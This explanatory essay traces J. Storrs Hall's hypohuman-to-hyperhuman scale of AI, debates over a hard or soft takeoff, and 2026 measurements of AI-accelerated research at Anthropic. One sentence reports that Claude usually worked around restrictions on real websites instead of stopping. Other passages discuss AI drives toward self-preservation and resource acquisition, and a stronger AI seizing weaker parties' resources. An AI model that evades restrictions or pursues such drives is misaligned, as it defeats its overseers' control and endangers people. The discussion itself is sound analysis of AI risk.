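# J. Storrs Hall's scale of machine intelligence, from hypohuman to hyperhuman

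## The six terms and what Hall meant by them

Hypohuman, diahuman, parahuman, allohuman, epihuman and hyperhuman describe kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing them with the human mind. The American computer scientist J. Storrs Hall introduced the terms in *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine*, a book for general readers published in May 2007. Four of them rank AI by ability: hypohuman AI is less able than people, diahuman AI is passing through the human range, epihuman AI is a little above it, and hyperhuman AI is far above it. Parahuman and allohuman describe how closely an AI resembles us, regardless of its ability.

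Hall came to the subject from engineering. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he worked as a computer systems architect at Rutgers University from 1985 to 1997 and earned his doctorate there in 1994, with a thesis on associative processing, a way of building computers that search all their memory at once. He then moved into nanotechnology, the attempt to build materials and machines atom by atom. Simon & Schuster's page for the 410-page book describes it as a layperson's guide that draws on thirty years in AI and computer science.

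The six terms come from chapter 15 of *Beyond AI*, "Kinds of Minds". Bookseller BookCurl's table of contents lists it between "An Economy of Mind" and "When", so readers meet the terms just before Hall turns to dates. A blogger who signs as Peter (2007), in a review also titled *Beyond AI*, divided the book into two parts. Roughly the first two thirds cover the state of AI and how it might take off, and the five closing chapters cover consciousness and ethics. "Kinds of Minds" is in the first part.

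### Why he wanted new words

Hall thought "human-equivalent" was a misleading name for a machine as clever as a person, because a machine's abilities do not all reach the human level at the same time. In 2007 the best chess programs already played better than any person, but no program could read and write as well as an ordinary adult.

*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), a survey of attempts to classify minds, quotes a proposal by the Czech scientist Ivan Havel to give every ability its own axis, so that each intelligence becomes a point in a space of many dimensions. People form a small cloud in that space. A machine that improves at a different rate along each axis can pass the cloud without ever entering it. By the time it can write a decent letter, for example, it may be a million times faster than any person at arithmetic. So "human-equivalent" may never describe the machine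 accurately, even if it eventually surpasses us at everything.

Hall wanted words for machines that had never been human, so he did not use "transhuman" or "posthuman." "Transhuman" already referred to people modifying themselves with technology, and "posthuman" to whatever such people might become.

Hall thought the remaining word, "superhuman", had too many meanings. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division, and a comic-book hero who can fly is superhuman in another sense. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge meant neither of these when he predicted, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), that humans would have the means to create "superhuman intelligence" within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. That essay did the most to spread the idea of a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence takes the future out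 of human hands. "Superhuman" also doesn't distinguish a machine slightly better than the best person from one that could outdo all of science, and Hall cared a good deal about that distinction.

### The four ranked stages

*Hypo* is Greek for "under", and Hall used it in two senses. A hypohuman AI is less capable than a human and is also under human rule. His example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which must obey people, and most of them fit both senses. Hall also put most of the AI of 2007 in this class, despite Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion ten years earlier. He expected AI of this kind to cause little trouble unless people put a stupid machine in charge of something that neither they nor the machine understood.

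The two senses of the prefix don't always apply together, though. A machine could surpass its owners and still obey them, or fall well short of them and escape their control, as computer viruses already do. The four stages are ordered by ability, and only the prefix of the lowest stage also carries the sense of being under rule.

*Dia* means "through" or "across", as in diameter. Diahuman AI has abilities that are crossing the human range, some well ahead of others. Strictly, the word names a phase in the technology's development, and a single system is diahuman only because it belongs to that phase. The human range is wide. In *Self-improving AI*, a journal article that grew out of another chapter of the book, Hall (2007) estimated that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140 and noted that scores of around 200 occur. He also suggested that people like Newton and Einstein saw things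 that others could not have seen however long they took. An AI with the all-round ability of an average adult would therefore still have most of this phase ahead of it.

Where the phase begins is less clear. If one ability within the human range is enough, it began with mechanical calculators. Hall evidently did not count that way, since he called the AI of 2007 mostly hypohuman even though Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. He seems to have considered the general level of AI's abilities, which is sensible but makes the boundary a matter of judgment.

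Hall expected that the diahuman stage would not much change the human condition. The world already holds about 7 billion minds of human ability, by Yampolskiy's count, so another few million made of silicon would be a small addition. Hall allowed one exception, cheap robot labour. If a machine that does a person's job costs far less than the person's wages, employers have a reason to prefer the machine, and the number of such machines does not stay small.

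It's a big exception, because most adults live by selling their labour, and a change in what labour is worth would affect most households. Hall did not regard the prospect as a threat. io9's *AI Expert Says We Should Welcome An Economic Takeover By Robots* quotes a later post of his for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, in which he asked why humanity should not "build machines to do the hard work we need done" and spend its time enjoying the resulting wealth. The answer depends on who owns the machines. A person with no job and no share in them doesn't enjoy the wealth, and the post's phrase "the human race as a whole" obscures this difference.

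*Epi* means "upon" or "after", as in epidermis and epilogue. Epihuman AI comes just after the diahuman stage and is just above the range of individual human beings, close enough to be continuous with it. Hall asked readers to imagine taking the ten smartest people they know, removing their egos, and copying each of them a hundred times, to get a thousand very bright people all willing to work on one project. He also suggested imagining one very bright person with a thousand times as long to do any task.

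Such an AI could do a lot of useful work and earn a lot of money. Hall thought it might lead a young industry, as Google had, but could not take over an established one, let alone the world. Peter quotes Hall calling the idea of a single AI winning control of the world by its own efforts "ludicrous", and complains that Hall gave the danger too little thought.

*Hyper* means "over" or "above", and in English it usually marks a greater excess than the Latin *super*. (A supersonic aircraft flies faster than sound, and a hypersonic one flies at more than five times the speed of sound.) Hall described a hyperhuman AI as a thousand epihuman AIs, tightly integrated. He expected it to outperform the whole scientific community at any task it took up, and to understand all scientific knowledge as a single body, which no human scientist can do. It is at this stage that Hall expected AI to transform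 society through its discoveries and inventions.

### Why parahuman and allohuman are not rungs

*Para* means "alongside", as in paramedic. A parahuman AI is built to work with people, so its designers give it a detailed model of how people think and feel. Hall's examples are a tutor who never loses patience and can tell what a pupil has misunderstood, and a con man who tailors his pitch to each victim. Both need to know what the other person believes, wants and will fall for. "Parahuman" therefore doesn't imply good conduct or a particular level of ability. A simple program that gives arithmetic lessons and notices frustration would be parahuman in design and hypohuman in power.

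*Allo* means "other". An AI may be allohuman because of its senses, the concepts its builders wire into it, or its motives. Hall's examples include Mr. Spock, the *Star Trek* officer who lives by logic and distrusts emotion, and an intelligent ant. Spock is a mild case, since he sees and hears much as his crewmates do and can command them. A worker ant finds its way largely by smell, leaves no offspring in most species, and spends its life working for the colony, so an intelligent ant might find our attachment to our own careers and children hard to understand. It would be allohuman whether it was duller than a person or far brighter.

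The two terms are therefore independent of the ranking, and either could apply to an epihuman or a hypohuman AI. Later readers have not always kept this distinction. Yampolskiy lists all six terms as stages that a developing AI may belong to, with parahuman and allohuman between diahuman and epihuman. In his list, parahuman means similar but not identical to humans, "as for example, augmented humans", and allohuman means as capable as humans in different areas. The first definition includes the modified people Hall had excluded when he rejected "transhuman". The second treats a difference of kind as a level of ability equal to ours. Yampolskiy also describes diahuman AI as falling short of general intelligence, whereas Hall's definition allows a general intelligence that is better than us at some things and worse at others.

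Hall thought the distinction between parahuman and allohuman would fade as AI advanced. His article on self-improvement suggests why. Hall observed there that people also have built-in limits. Nobody can visualise a four-dimensional object, yet mathematicians learn to represent such objects, work with them and predict their properties. Physics students similarly replace their inborn sense of up, down and solid ground with a picture of planets moving through space. If learning can take a mind that far beyond its original abilities, those abilities matter less the more it learns. An AI that started with an ant's senses could study human psychology until it tutored as well as any machine designed to tutor.

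That works for senses and concepts, but motives are harder because a mind can learn exactly what people want without coming to want it, as a con man does. Yampolskiy cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goals. If Bostrom is right, a very advanced AI might still have allohuman goals even if it talked and reasoned about human concerns so fluently that nobody could tell whether its designers had begun from a human pattern. The difference would remain, though it would be hard to see.

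### A thousand people, a million people

Hall measured machine intelligence in numbers of people because he thought human beings could already, in principle, learn anything that can be learned. He called this level of ability "universality" (more exactly, the level at which a mind can improve itself without limit), and concluded that machines beyond it would be faster than us and have more capacity, but would not differ from us in quality. If he was right, a headcount is a fair unit. But if some minds can have thoughts that no number of people could have, a headcount doesn't work as a unit for the upper half of the scale.

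Hall supposed that an epihuman AI, equal to ten of the smartest people anyone knows copied a hundred times each, could earn $100 million a year from consulting and new businesses. That comes to $100,000 for each of the thousand people. The estimate is cautious, since $100,000 was an ordinary salary for an American professional in 2007 and the figure adds nothing for their perfect cooperation.

Hall valued such an AI, as an asset, at $1 billion. The usual formula for the present value of a permanent fixed income is the yearly income divided by the discount rate, the rate at which a buyer marks down money that arrives later. An income of $100 million a year and a value of $1 billion imply a discount rate of 10%, a fairly normal return to ask of a risky business. The assumption that the income is permanent is doubtful, because Hall also expected computers of the same price to become a thousand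 times faster in ten years. The owner of an epihuman AI would therefore soon face much cheaper competitors. If the income lasted only ten years, the same rate would give a value of about $614 million. Either value fits the general scale Hall was describing, that of a good medium-sized company.

Hall offers two alternative pictures of an epihuman AI, a thousand people or one person with a thousand times as long to think. Both amount to a thousand years of thought for every year one person would put in, but they are different things.

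If 5% of a job must be done in sequence and any number of people can share the rest, a thousand people finish it a little under 20 times sooner than one person, and most of them are idle most of that time. This follows from Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer design, which gives the gain in speed from *n* workers as 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the share of the work that must be done in sequence. Here *s* = 0.05 and *n* = 1,000. A single mind that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the job a thousand times sooner. The "thousand times as long" is useful only if it means speed of this kind, since someone who takes a thousand years over a one-year task saves no time. Hall must have known about this limit, given the subject of his thesis.

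The advantage reverses when the delay lies outside the mind. If 5% of the job is waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set, the fast thinker can also finish only about twenty times faster, but a thousand people can at least run a thousand experiments at once.

A second difference comes from Hall's own work. Hall asked whether a lone thinker, however fast and long-lived, might become so set in his ways that he stays in "some local maximum of knowledge", a position from which every small change looks like a step down. A community avoids this because its members have different biases, and somebody's turns out to fit the facts. By that argument, the thousand people are much less likely to get stuck than the one, but more likely than their number suggests, because the hundred copies of each person start with the same bias. The ten originals provide ten points of view, and there would not be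 many more until experience had made the copies think differently from one another.

Extra time also doesn't make up for a lack of ability. Hall wrote that chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, no matter how long they work on it. This is presumably why the person with a thousand times as long has to be "very bright".

A hyperhuman AI is another thousandfold step up, equal to a thousand epihuman AIs of a thousand bright people each, or a million bright people in all. Hall nevertheless placed it on the scale of the entire human race, which is thousands of times larger. The table uses Yampolskiy's figure of 7 billion for the world's population. Three of its rows use Hall's own figures of about 140 for a research scientist's IQ and roughly 1%, from American statistics, for the share of the population who become scientists or engineers.

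| Group | Number of people | Multiple of one hyperhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| One epihuman AI | 1 thousand | 0.001 |
| One hyperhuman AI | 1 million | 1 |
| Scientists and engineers in the United States (1% of about 300 million) | 3 million | 3 |
| People worldwide with an IQ of 140 or more (about 1 in 260 on the usual scale) | 27 million | 27 |
| Scientists and engineers worldwide, if 1% held everywhere | 70 million | 70 |
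| Everyone alive | 7 billion | 7,000 |

By these figures, a hyperhuman AI is equivalent to a million people, a third as many as work in American science and engineering. To match humanity, each of the million would have to be worth 7,000 ordinary people. A third thousandfold step, to a billion bright people, would still reach only a seventh of the world's population.

Quality might make up for the difference in numbers in research, where a few people make a large share of the discoveries. Hall estimated that only about a thousand top people were then working on the basic questions of AI. If science consists of something like a thousand fields of that size (a guess, but not a wild one), a million top people would be everyone at the front of every field. That would support Hall's other claim, that a hyperhuman AI could outstrip the scientific community. The argument doesn't extend to the whole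 human race, because people also grow food, nurse the sick and bring up children, and in work like that a brilliant person can't do the work of 7,000 others.

Even the claim about science depends on the words "tightly integrated" in the definition. A million scientists already exist, but they don't act as one mind. They repeat each other's experiments, withhold results until they can publish, and can read only a small fraction of what their colleagues write. A thousand epihuman AIs would form 499,500 possible pairs, and whatever one AI learned would have to reach the others, in a form they could use, before they spent time rediscovering it.

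## Would AI climb gradually or suddenly?

Hall's four stages are in order, but they don't specify how quickly AI would move through them. AI might take decades to cross the human range, or it might go from below us to far above us in a weekend. Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it the takeoff, which is "hard" if it is sudden and "soft" if it is gradual. Hall expected a soft takeoff. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, the twentieth chapter of his book, he wrote that "a full decade" would most likely pass between the first general AIs able to extend themselves and AIs significantly more capable than people.

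### The feedback loop

The case for a sudden jump goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge based his 1993 prediction on the same process.

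The philosopher David Chalmers later argued that this loop requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine, as Yampolskiy (2015) reports in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Otherwise, self-improvement can stop almost at once. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second and soon nothing, for a total of about 24%.

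Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, stressed how fast a machine might think. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reports Yudkowsky's calculation that a mind speeded up a millionfold would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Vinge and Bostrom worried that a self-improving machine could arrive too quickly for people to guide it. Engineers can study and correct a flawed machine if they have ten years, but they can do very little in ten days. From 2008 Yudkowsky debated how suddenly AI would advance with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected many firms to advance together rather than one project to leap ahead. They published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

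A machine might also start the loop without being asked. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) imagined someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Such a person would burn fuel driving in circles. A system that can change itself has a reason to remove such flaws and use its resources better, whatever its goal is. Even a chess program would have a reason to improve itself, since a better program wins more games.

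### The bootstrap fallacy

Many AI researchers in 2007 thought the loop of self-improvement would never start. They called the idea of an endlessly self-improving machine the bootstrap fallacy, after the impossible feat of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps. Hall examined their arguments in his article on self-improving AI, then answered them.

Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species has a limit to what it can learn. People may have one too. Children acquire language in a definite phase and then settle into a stable adult understanding of the world, and nobody has observed a brain improving itself exponentially.

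The history of AI was no more encouraging. Self-improvement was among the seven topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the field's founding meeting. Fifty years later, programs that learned from experience could do so only within a predefined area, and programs with a wider scope gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts by altering small programs that represented known ones, and Eurisko could also alter the rules of thumb that guided its search. Both began well but then stalled. As a structure grows, the number of possible changes to it grows much faster than the number of useful ones, so the search slows down.

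There is also a theoretical argument based on inductive bias, the assumptions a learner brings to its data. A learner with strong assumptions can learn quickly from few examples, but only on problems that fit those assumptions. Weak assumptions would let it work on any problem, but it would learn far too slowly on those of realistic size. On this view, any learner fast enough to be useful must be narrow.

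Hall responded to AM's record by pointing to evolution, which faces the same search problem and by the same reasoning should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it did not, he argued, some technique must keep the search manageable as complexity grows. This is a fair reply, but evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to search with, so it tells us little about how soon a machine could do the same.

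Hall considered the scientific community his most compelling example of "universality", an unlimited ability to learn. A single scientist has a slow memory, fixed habits and a short life, but the community outlasts its members, replaces its own basic theories from time to time, and has no evident upper limit on what it can learn. If engineers can build one machine of human ability, they can build a community of such machines. Hall concluded that universality is real, and that science has reached it even if the average person falls just short.

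A few centuries of scientific progress cannot prove that there is no limit. The number of scientists also grew enormously over that time, so some of the progress came from adding people rather than from better ways of learning. But to answer the sceptics, Hall needed only an example of a learner that keeps going long past the point where AM stopped, and science is one.

Later theory gives some support to Hall's emphasis on a community working in the world. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Matthew Mahoney that the *n*th version of a self-improving program can contain only about log *n* more information than the first. If the program works alone, anyone can reconstruct version *n* by running the original and counting to *n*, so the only new information is the number itself, which is about 20 bits for the millionth version. Such a program could still become faster, or work out more consequences of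 what it already contains. Scientists don't have this limit, because they keep getting new information from experiments.

Hall therefore agreed with Good that machines could improve themselves without limit, and with the sceptics that getting started is hard. In his view, AIs would first have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community. Speed alone might not be enough. Hall calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same price would complete a college course in ten minutes and a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But he wondered whether such a machine with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 began to improve itself rapidly.

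### One more scientist

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall argued that the first AI computer scientist would hardly matter, because it would add just one researcher to a field already trying to improve AI. Progress would speed up noticeably only when the combined effort of AIs began to rival that of the human field, by which point they would already be epihuman. He put both the front rank of the field and the capacity of an epihuman AI at about a thousand people, so a single machine scientist would add 0.1 per cent to that front rank, while an epihuman AI would double it.

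Hall expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper in ten years. At that rate, a laboratory that can just afford one machine scientist could afford a thousand a decade later, which agrees with his estimate for the takeoff. A larger budget would shorten the wait, since a laboratory that can afford 32 at the start could afford a thousand after five years.

Another reason Hall gave for delay is that people take years to mature and about ten more to become expert in a field. This applies to the first machine expert but much less to the second, because, as Hall noted later in the chapter, the simplest way for AIs to reproduce is to copy the program.

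Hall did allow for one way AI could take off suddenly. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought that intelligence might need far less computing power than the brain appears to use. Hall compared this to flight, since an aeroplane flies with far fewer moving parts than a bird has. If somebody found a simple, general learning algorithm, ordinary office computers could run it, and a shortage of hardware would no longer slow progress. Hall suspected that Minsky was closer to the truth than most researchers admitted, but he expected that AI would still need search that takes a lot of computing power.

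In 2008 Hall presented "Engineering Utopia" at the workshop that followed AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Citing that paper, Yampolskiy describes the view that self-improvement needs hyperhuman ability to "get the ball rolling" as a kind of "Catch 22", because a machine would already need to be far more capable than humans to make itself that capable. This threshold is higher than the epihuman one Hall had set a year earlier. His reason was that an AI working on its own hardware would have to compete with Intel, so it would do better to earn money at some useful job and buy its upgrades.

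The trap is only partial because people and companies keep improving the machine. Yampolskiy reports that Hall's analysis led to growth at twice the rate of Moore's law. By Hall's figure for Moore's law, that means a thousandfold gain in five years and a millionfold gain in ten. If we measure ability by the number of people a machine can match, as Hall did, a machine equal to one bright person would be epihuman after five years and hyperhuman after ten, which is fast but much slower than a climb over a weekend.

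The dispute depends mostly on whether AI becomes good at AI research before or after it becomes good at most other work. Hall called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed parts of AI, and predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". If he was right, then by the time AI could contribute much to its own design, it would already be in every office, with many owners and years of experience behind it. But if AI research comes early, AI could start improving itself while it is still poor at much else, and the remaining abilities may follow too quickly for anyone to prepare. In IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel name only one prerequisite for an explosion, which is an AI smart enough to understand its own design. Such an AI could still be poor at most other work.

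### Programmers came early

Hall had the order wrong, at least for programming. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. This doesn't settle whether the climb would be gradual or sudden, because people can use a technology to build its successor without speeding up progress much. Yudkowsky proposed a test in his 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, in response to the repeated claim that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He asked how much the rate of progress of Intel's engineers would change if they had only computers from 1998, or if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that they couldn't copy the hardware.

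More code does not automatically mean more research, either. The discussion of a 2026 post by Thomas Kwa, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, explains why. With code easier to produce, a team can try more ideas and still find good ones no more often than before. If half of a researcher's time goes to work that extra code can't replace, then even instantaneous coding can at most double the researcher's output.

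The nearest thing to Yudkowsky's test is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen staff and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

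*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so the acceleration is better supported than its cause.

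A doubled pace implies a much larger change in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If the growth in computing power stays the same, the methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

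rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, twice the discoveries require four times the labour, and three times the discoveries require nine times. Cotra adjusts for the easy ideas having already been found, and arrives at roughly ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold. By tenfold labour, Cotra means one person who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than ten people, who would get in each other's way. This is a smaller-scale version of the second of Hall's two pictures of an epihuman AI.

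If the tenfold figure is about right, Hall's claim about acceleration has held up better than his claim about programmers. AI's share of the research labour had grown well past the human share by the time progress doubled. Hall imagined a complete machine scientist joining the field as a colleague, but AI instead took over parts of every researcher's job. METR had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026 for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. Hall might have expected such acceleration too, since in his idea of diahuman AI, some abilities are far more advanced than others.

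None of this shows whether the takeoff will be hard or soft, because one measured doubling of the pace is compatible with either. METR's central estimate means that Anthropic made about two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. If the pace stays there, every further year brings another two years' worth, which is fast but steady. If the pace instead doubles after every two years' worth of progress, the next two years' worth takes six months, the one after it takes three, and infinitely many such steps fit within a year.

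Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, leans towards the runaway version and points out that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, Good's loop.) Cotra also takes this possibility seriously, but points out that each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The human workforce grows only at its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the doubled pace. Much of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, unlike setting the direction of research.

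Even the start of the acceleration is hard to date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. The title of another METR study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

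### What a hyperhuman AI will want

Hall closed the chapter that introduced his six terms by asking what a hyperhuman AI will want. He gave an answer on 9 September 2007 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, in a talk his *Curriculum Vitae* lists as "Asimov's Laws of Robotics: Revised". Neither of the two accounts of the talk, Bailey's and Singularity News' *Revising Asimov's Three Laws* (2007), mentions the six kinds of AI.

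Asimov's fictional robots must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Their makers build the laws into the circuits. Hall objected that real AIs would be software and would, he hoped, improve themselves, so they could rewrite any law they came with. Nor can a legislator foresee the situations that a law will have to cover. Hall asked his audience to imagine Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon almost four thousand years ago, trying to write laws for the Enron accounting scandal. (Hammurabi might have managed. Bailey found a rule in the Code under which a herdsman who makes false returns must repay the owner ten times the loss.)

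Hall wanted instead to give machines a conscience that could extend moral rules to new cases, and he compared this to raising children. Under the replacement laws he then offered, a robot should understand as much as possible, especially what Singularity News prints as "mimetic evolution" and explains through Aristotle's theory of imitation. Hall almost certainly said "memetic", a word he uses in his book for the way ideas spread, vary and compete somewhat as genes do. He regarded that process as the source of morals.

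Hall's laws also required a robot to be open source, so that outsiders could inspect its motives. He was thinking of corporations, which he expected computer systems to run by 2050. Hanson had remarked to him that companies are superhuman psychopaths and that we have survived living among them. Hall partly credited auditors for this. The remaining laws required a robot to understand economics, follow the Scout Law, which runs from "trustworthy" to "reverent", and do a good turn daily.

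But Hall acknowledged in his book that an AI able to delete a law could also delete its conscience. He proposed looking for invariants, traits that a mind would choose to keep however much it changed itself. An AI that understands economics would be unlikely to see forgetting it as an improvement, and an AI whose promises others can verify gains too much from their trust to give it up. This argument covers the first three of his laws quite well but does much less for the Scout Law, because a machine can benefit from being trusted without being kind, and kindness is the trait that people would most want it to keep.

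Omohundro, who spoke at the same meeting, offered better grounds for hope on this point. A system judges every change by its present goals, so it has a strong reason to protect those goals, and it will protect kindness if that is one of them. But if kindness is only a rule that gets in the way of another goal, the system has a reason to remove it. Omohundro also argued that almost any goal gives a machine drives to preserve itself and to acquire more matter, energy and space, which would put it in competition with us.

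Hall thought trade would keep the peace, because two parties of unequal ability can both gain from it. In his example, you can make 8 widgets or 4 doohickeys in an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make 1 of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and he makes 8 doohickeys. You give him 12 widgets for all 8 doohickeys, which saves you half an hour of work and him four hours.

The arithmetic is correct, but suppose you are a thousand times more productive. The same day's trade with Joe then saves you 1.8 seconds. If the land and energy that keep Joe alive are worth more to you than that time, you would gain more by taking them. Trade protects the weaker party only when the stronger one can't take what it wants or would lose too much by doing so. Omohundro saw this problem and suggested that weak systems might scramble their stores of energy so that a conqueror could not use them.

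The blogger Peter McCluskey shared Hall's scepticism about a very fast takeoff but doubted that trade would be enough. He worried that AIs might improve at different rates for long enough to make most of Hall's discussion of ethics irrelevant. This could happen even in a slow takeoff. If two AIs start level and one doubles its ability every year while the other takes eighteen months, the first will be 32 times as able after fifteen years. McCluskey was also unimpressed by Hall's observation that career criminals tend to be unintelligent, since one clever criminal with enough power can do more harm than all the others.

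Hall used the Neanderthals to show how much a general ability to learn matters. In his account, they lived through an ice age in Europe with technology that barely changed in a hundred thousand years, then disappeared within about 6,000 years of modern humans' arrival. McCluskey asked whether the Neanderthals would have survived if they had learned to trade with modern humans, which is an awkward question for Hall. McCluskey thought the answer was not obvious.

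## Hall's forecasts and what happened

Hall expected capable machines to arrive soon. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029, by conversing so well that judges took it for a person. Hall thought this too cautious. He had said the same about an earlier book of Kurzweil's, and Kurzweil told him that no other reviewer had. In The Futurist's *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), Hall wrote that programmers could already build an expert program for any well-defined field. He thought the advances needed to make such programs self-taught might come "easily in the next decade", ten to twenty years earlier than Kurzweil expected.

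### The forecasts of 2006 to 2011

A forecast that something "could" happen is hard to refute. If Hall meant programs that teach themselves to master a single field, he was right with little time to spare. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, after learning from records of human games and from games against itself. But Hall hoped for more than AlphaGo, which learned only Go. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, Hall (2006) called a program that "learns and extends itself" the key watershed in AI.

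In the same article, Hall named corporate management as the most likely place for strong AI to appear first, followed by the military. He reasoned that weaker AI would be good enough for most other profitable work, while corporations could afford the best AI and would gain from better decisions. The first widely used general AI was instead ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI released to the public in November 2022, and companies then used AI for programming well before management. Hall's Summit forecast was that information systems would run most corporations by 2050, which is still 24 years away. According to Singularity News, he expected these systems' first law to be "make a profit".

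Hall also warned in 2006 that a strong AI given rules and boundaries would probably find its way around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its AI, Claude, doing this on real websites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Hall reasoned that a system that learns must also modify itself, but a machine can look for a way around a restriction without modifying itself.

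In *Beyond AI*, Hall wrote that AI was entering the early diahuman phase. Around the end of 2008, he predicted in *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision* that "the loop" would close in AI within a decade, meaning that AI would start helping to build better AI. His example of an open loop was the satellite navigation unit, which would have astonished an AI researcher of the 1960s but does not help anyone build the next AI device. The loop was still mostly open in 2018. AI's large share of the research at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that the loop has begun to close, several years later than Hall predicted.

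Hall became more cautious in a series of posts that the Foresight Institute published after its 2010 conference. In *AI: how close are we?*, he called all existing AI "distinctly hypohuman", a step back from what he had written in 2007. His standard was now a machine that could do the whole range of things people can do, as flexibly as people do them, and learn them in the same way. A practical test was whether a machine could do human jobs.

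He nevertheless thought that programmers knew enough to build the equivalent of "a dull but functional human", running on one rack of servers. It would take a huge, coordinated project, and nobody would pay for that to get one more dull worker. Hall expected cheaper hardware and better software to change the economics, quite possibly by 2020, and said AI would take off only then. His date was good, and he was right that it would take large projects. But he expected engineers to program in the skills described in the standard AI textbook, one after another, whereas AI companies spent the money on training general learners on enormous amounts of text. Hall had noticed that if the textbook was thin anywhere, it was on how to extract structure from raw data, which turned out to matter most.

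He came closer in Foresight Institute's *AI summing up*, where he argued that AI would rise into the diahuman range through imitation. A machine of 2010 might copy someone's broom strokes in one particular room, but he wanted one that could watch a lot of sweeping and work out how to sweep a room it had never seen. For 2020 he predicted no superintelligence, and not even an AI that could educate itself by reading Wikipedia. But he gave at least a 50% chance to AIs that could learn something from imitation and careful verbal coaching.

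*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., May 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had learned to predict the next word in web pages, books and Wikipedia, which is a kind of imitation. Given a written instruction and a few worked examples, it could often do a task it had not been specifically trained for. This is very close to what Hall had described. His Wikipedia forecast also looks too pessimistic, unless "educate itself" includes choosing what to read, which OpenAI's engineers did for GPT-3.

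Hall's best technical guess was about analogy. In Foresight Institute's *Analogical Quadrature*, he argued that AI needed a general way to solve problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", so that it could adapt a remembered action to a new situation. If concepts were points in a space, the answer would be C + B − A. The hard part was finding the right point for each concept. Three years later, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov and colleagues at Google, 2013) described a program that learned to place words in such a space by predicting which words occur near each other. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point whose nearest word was "queen". Language models still start by turning text into points of this kind.

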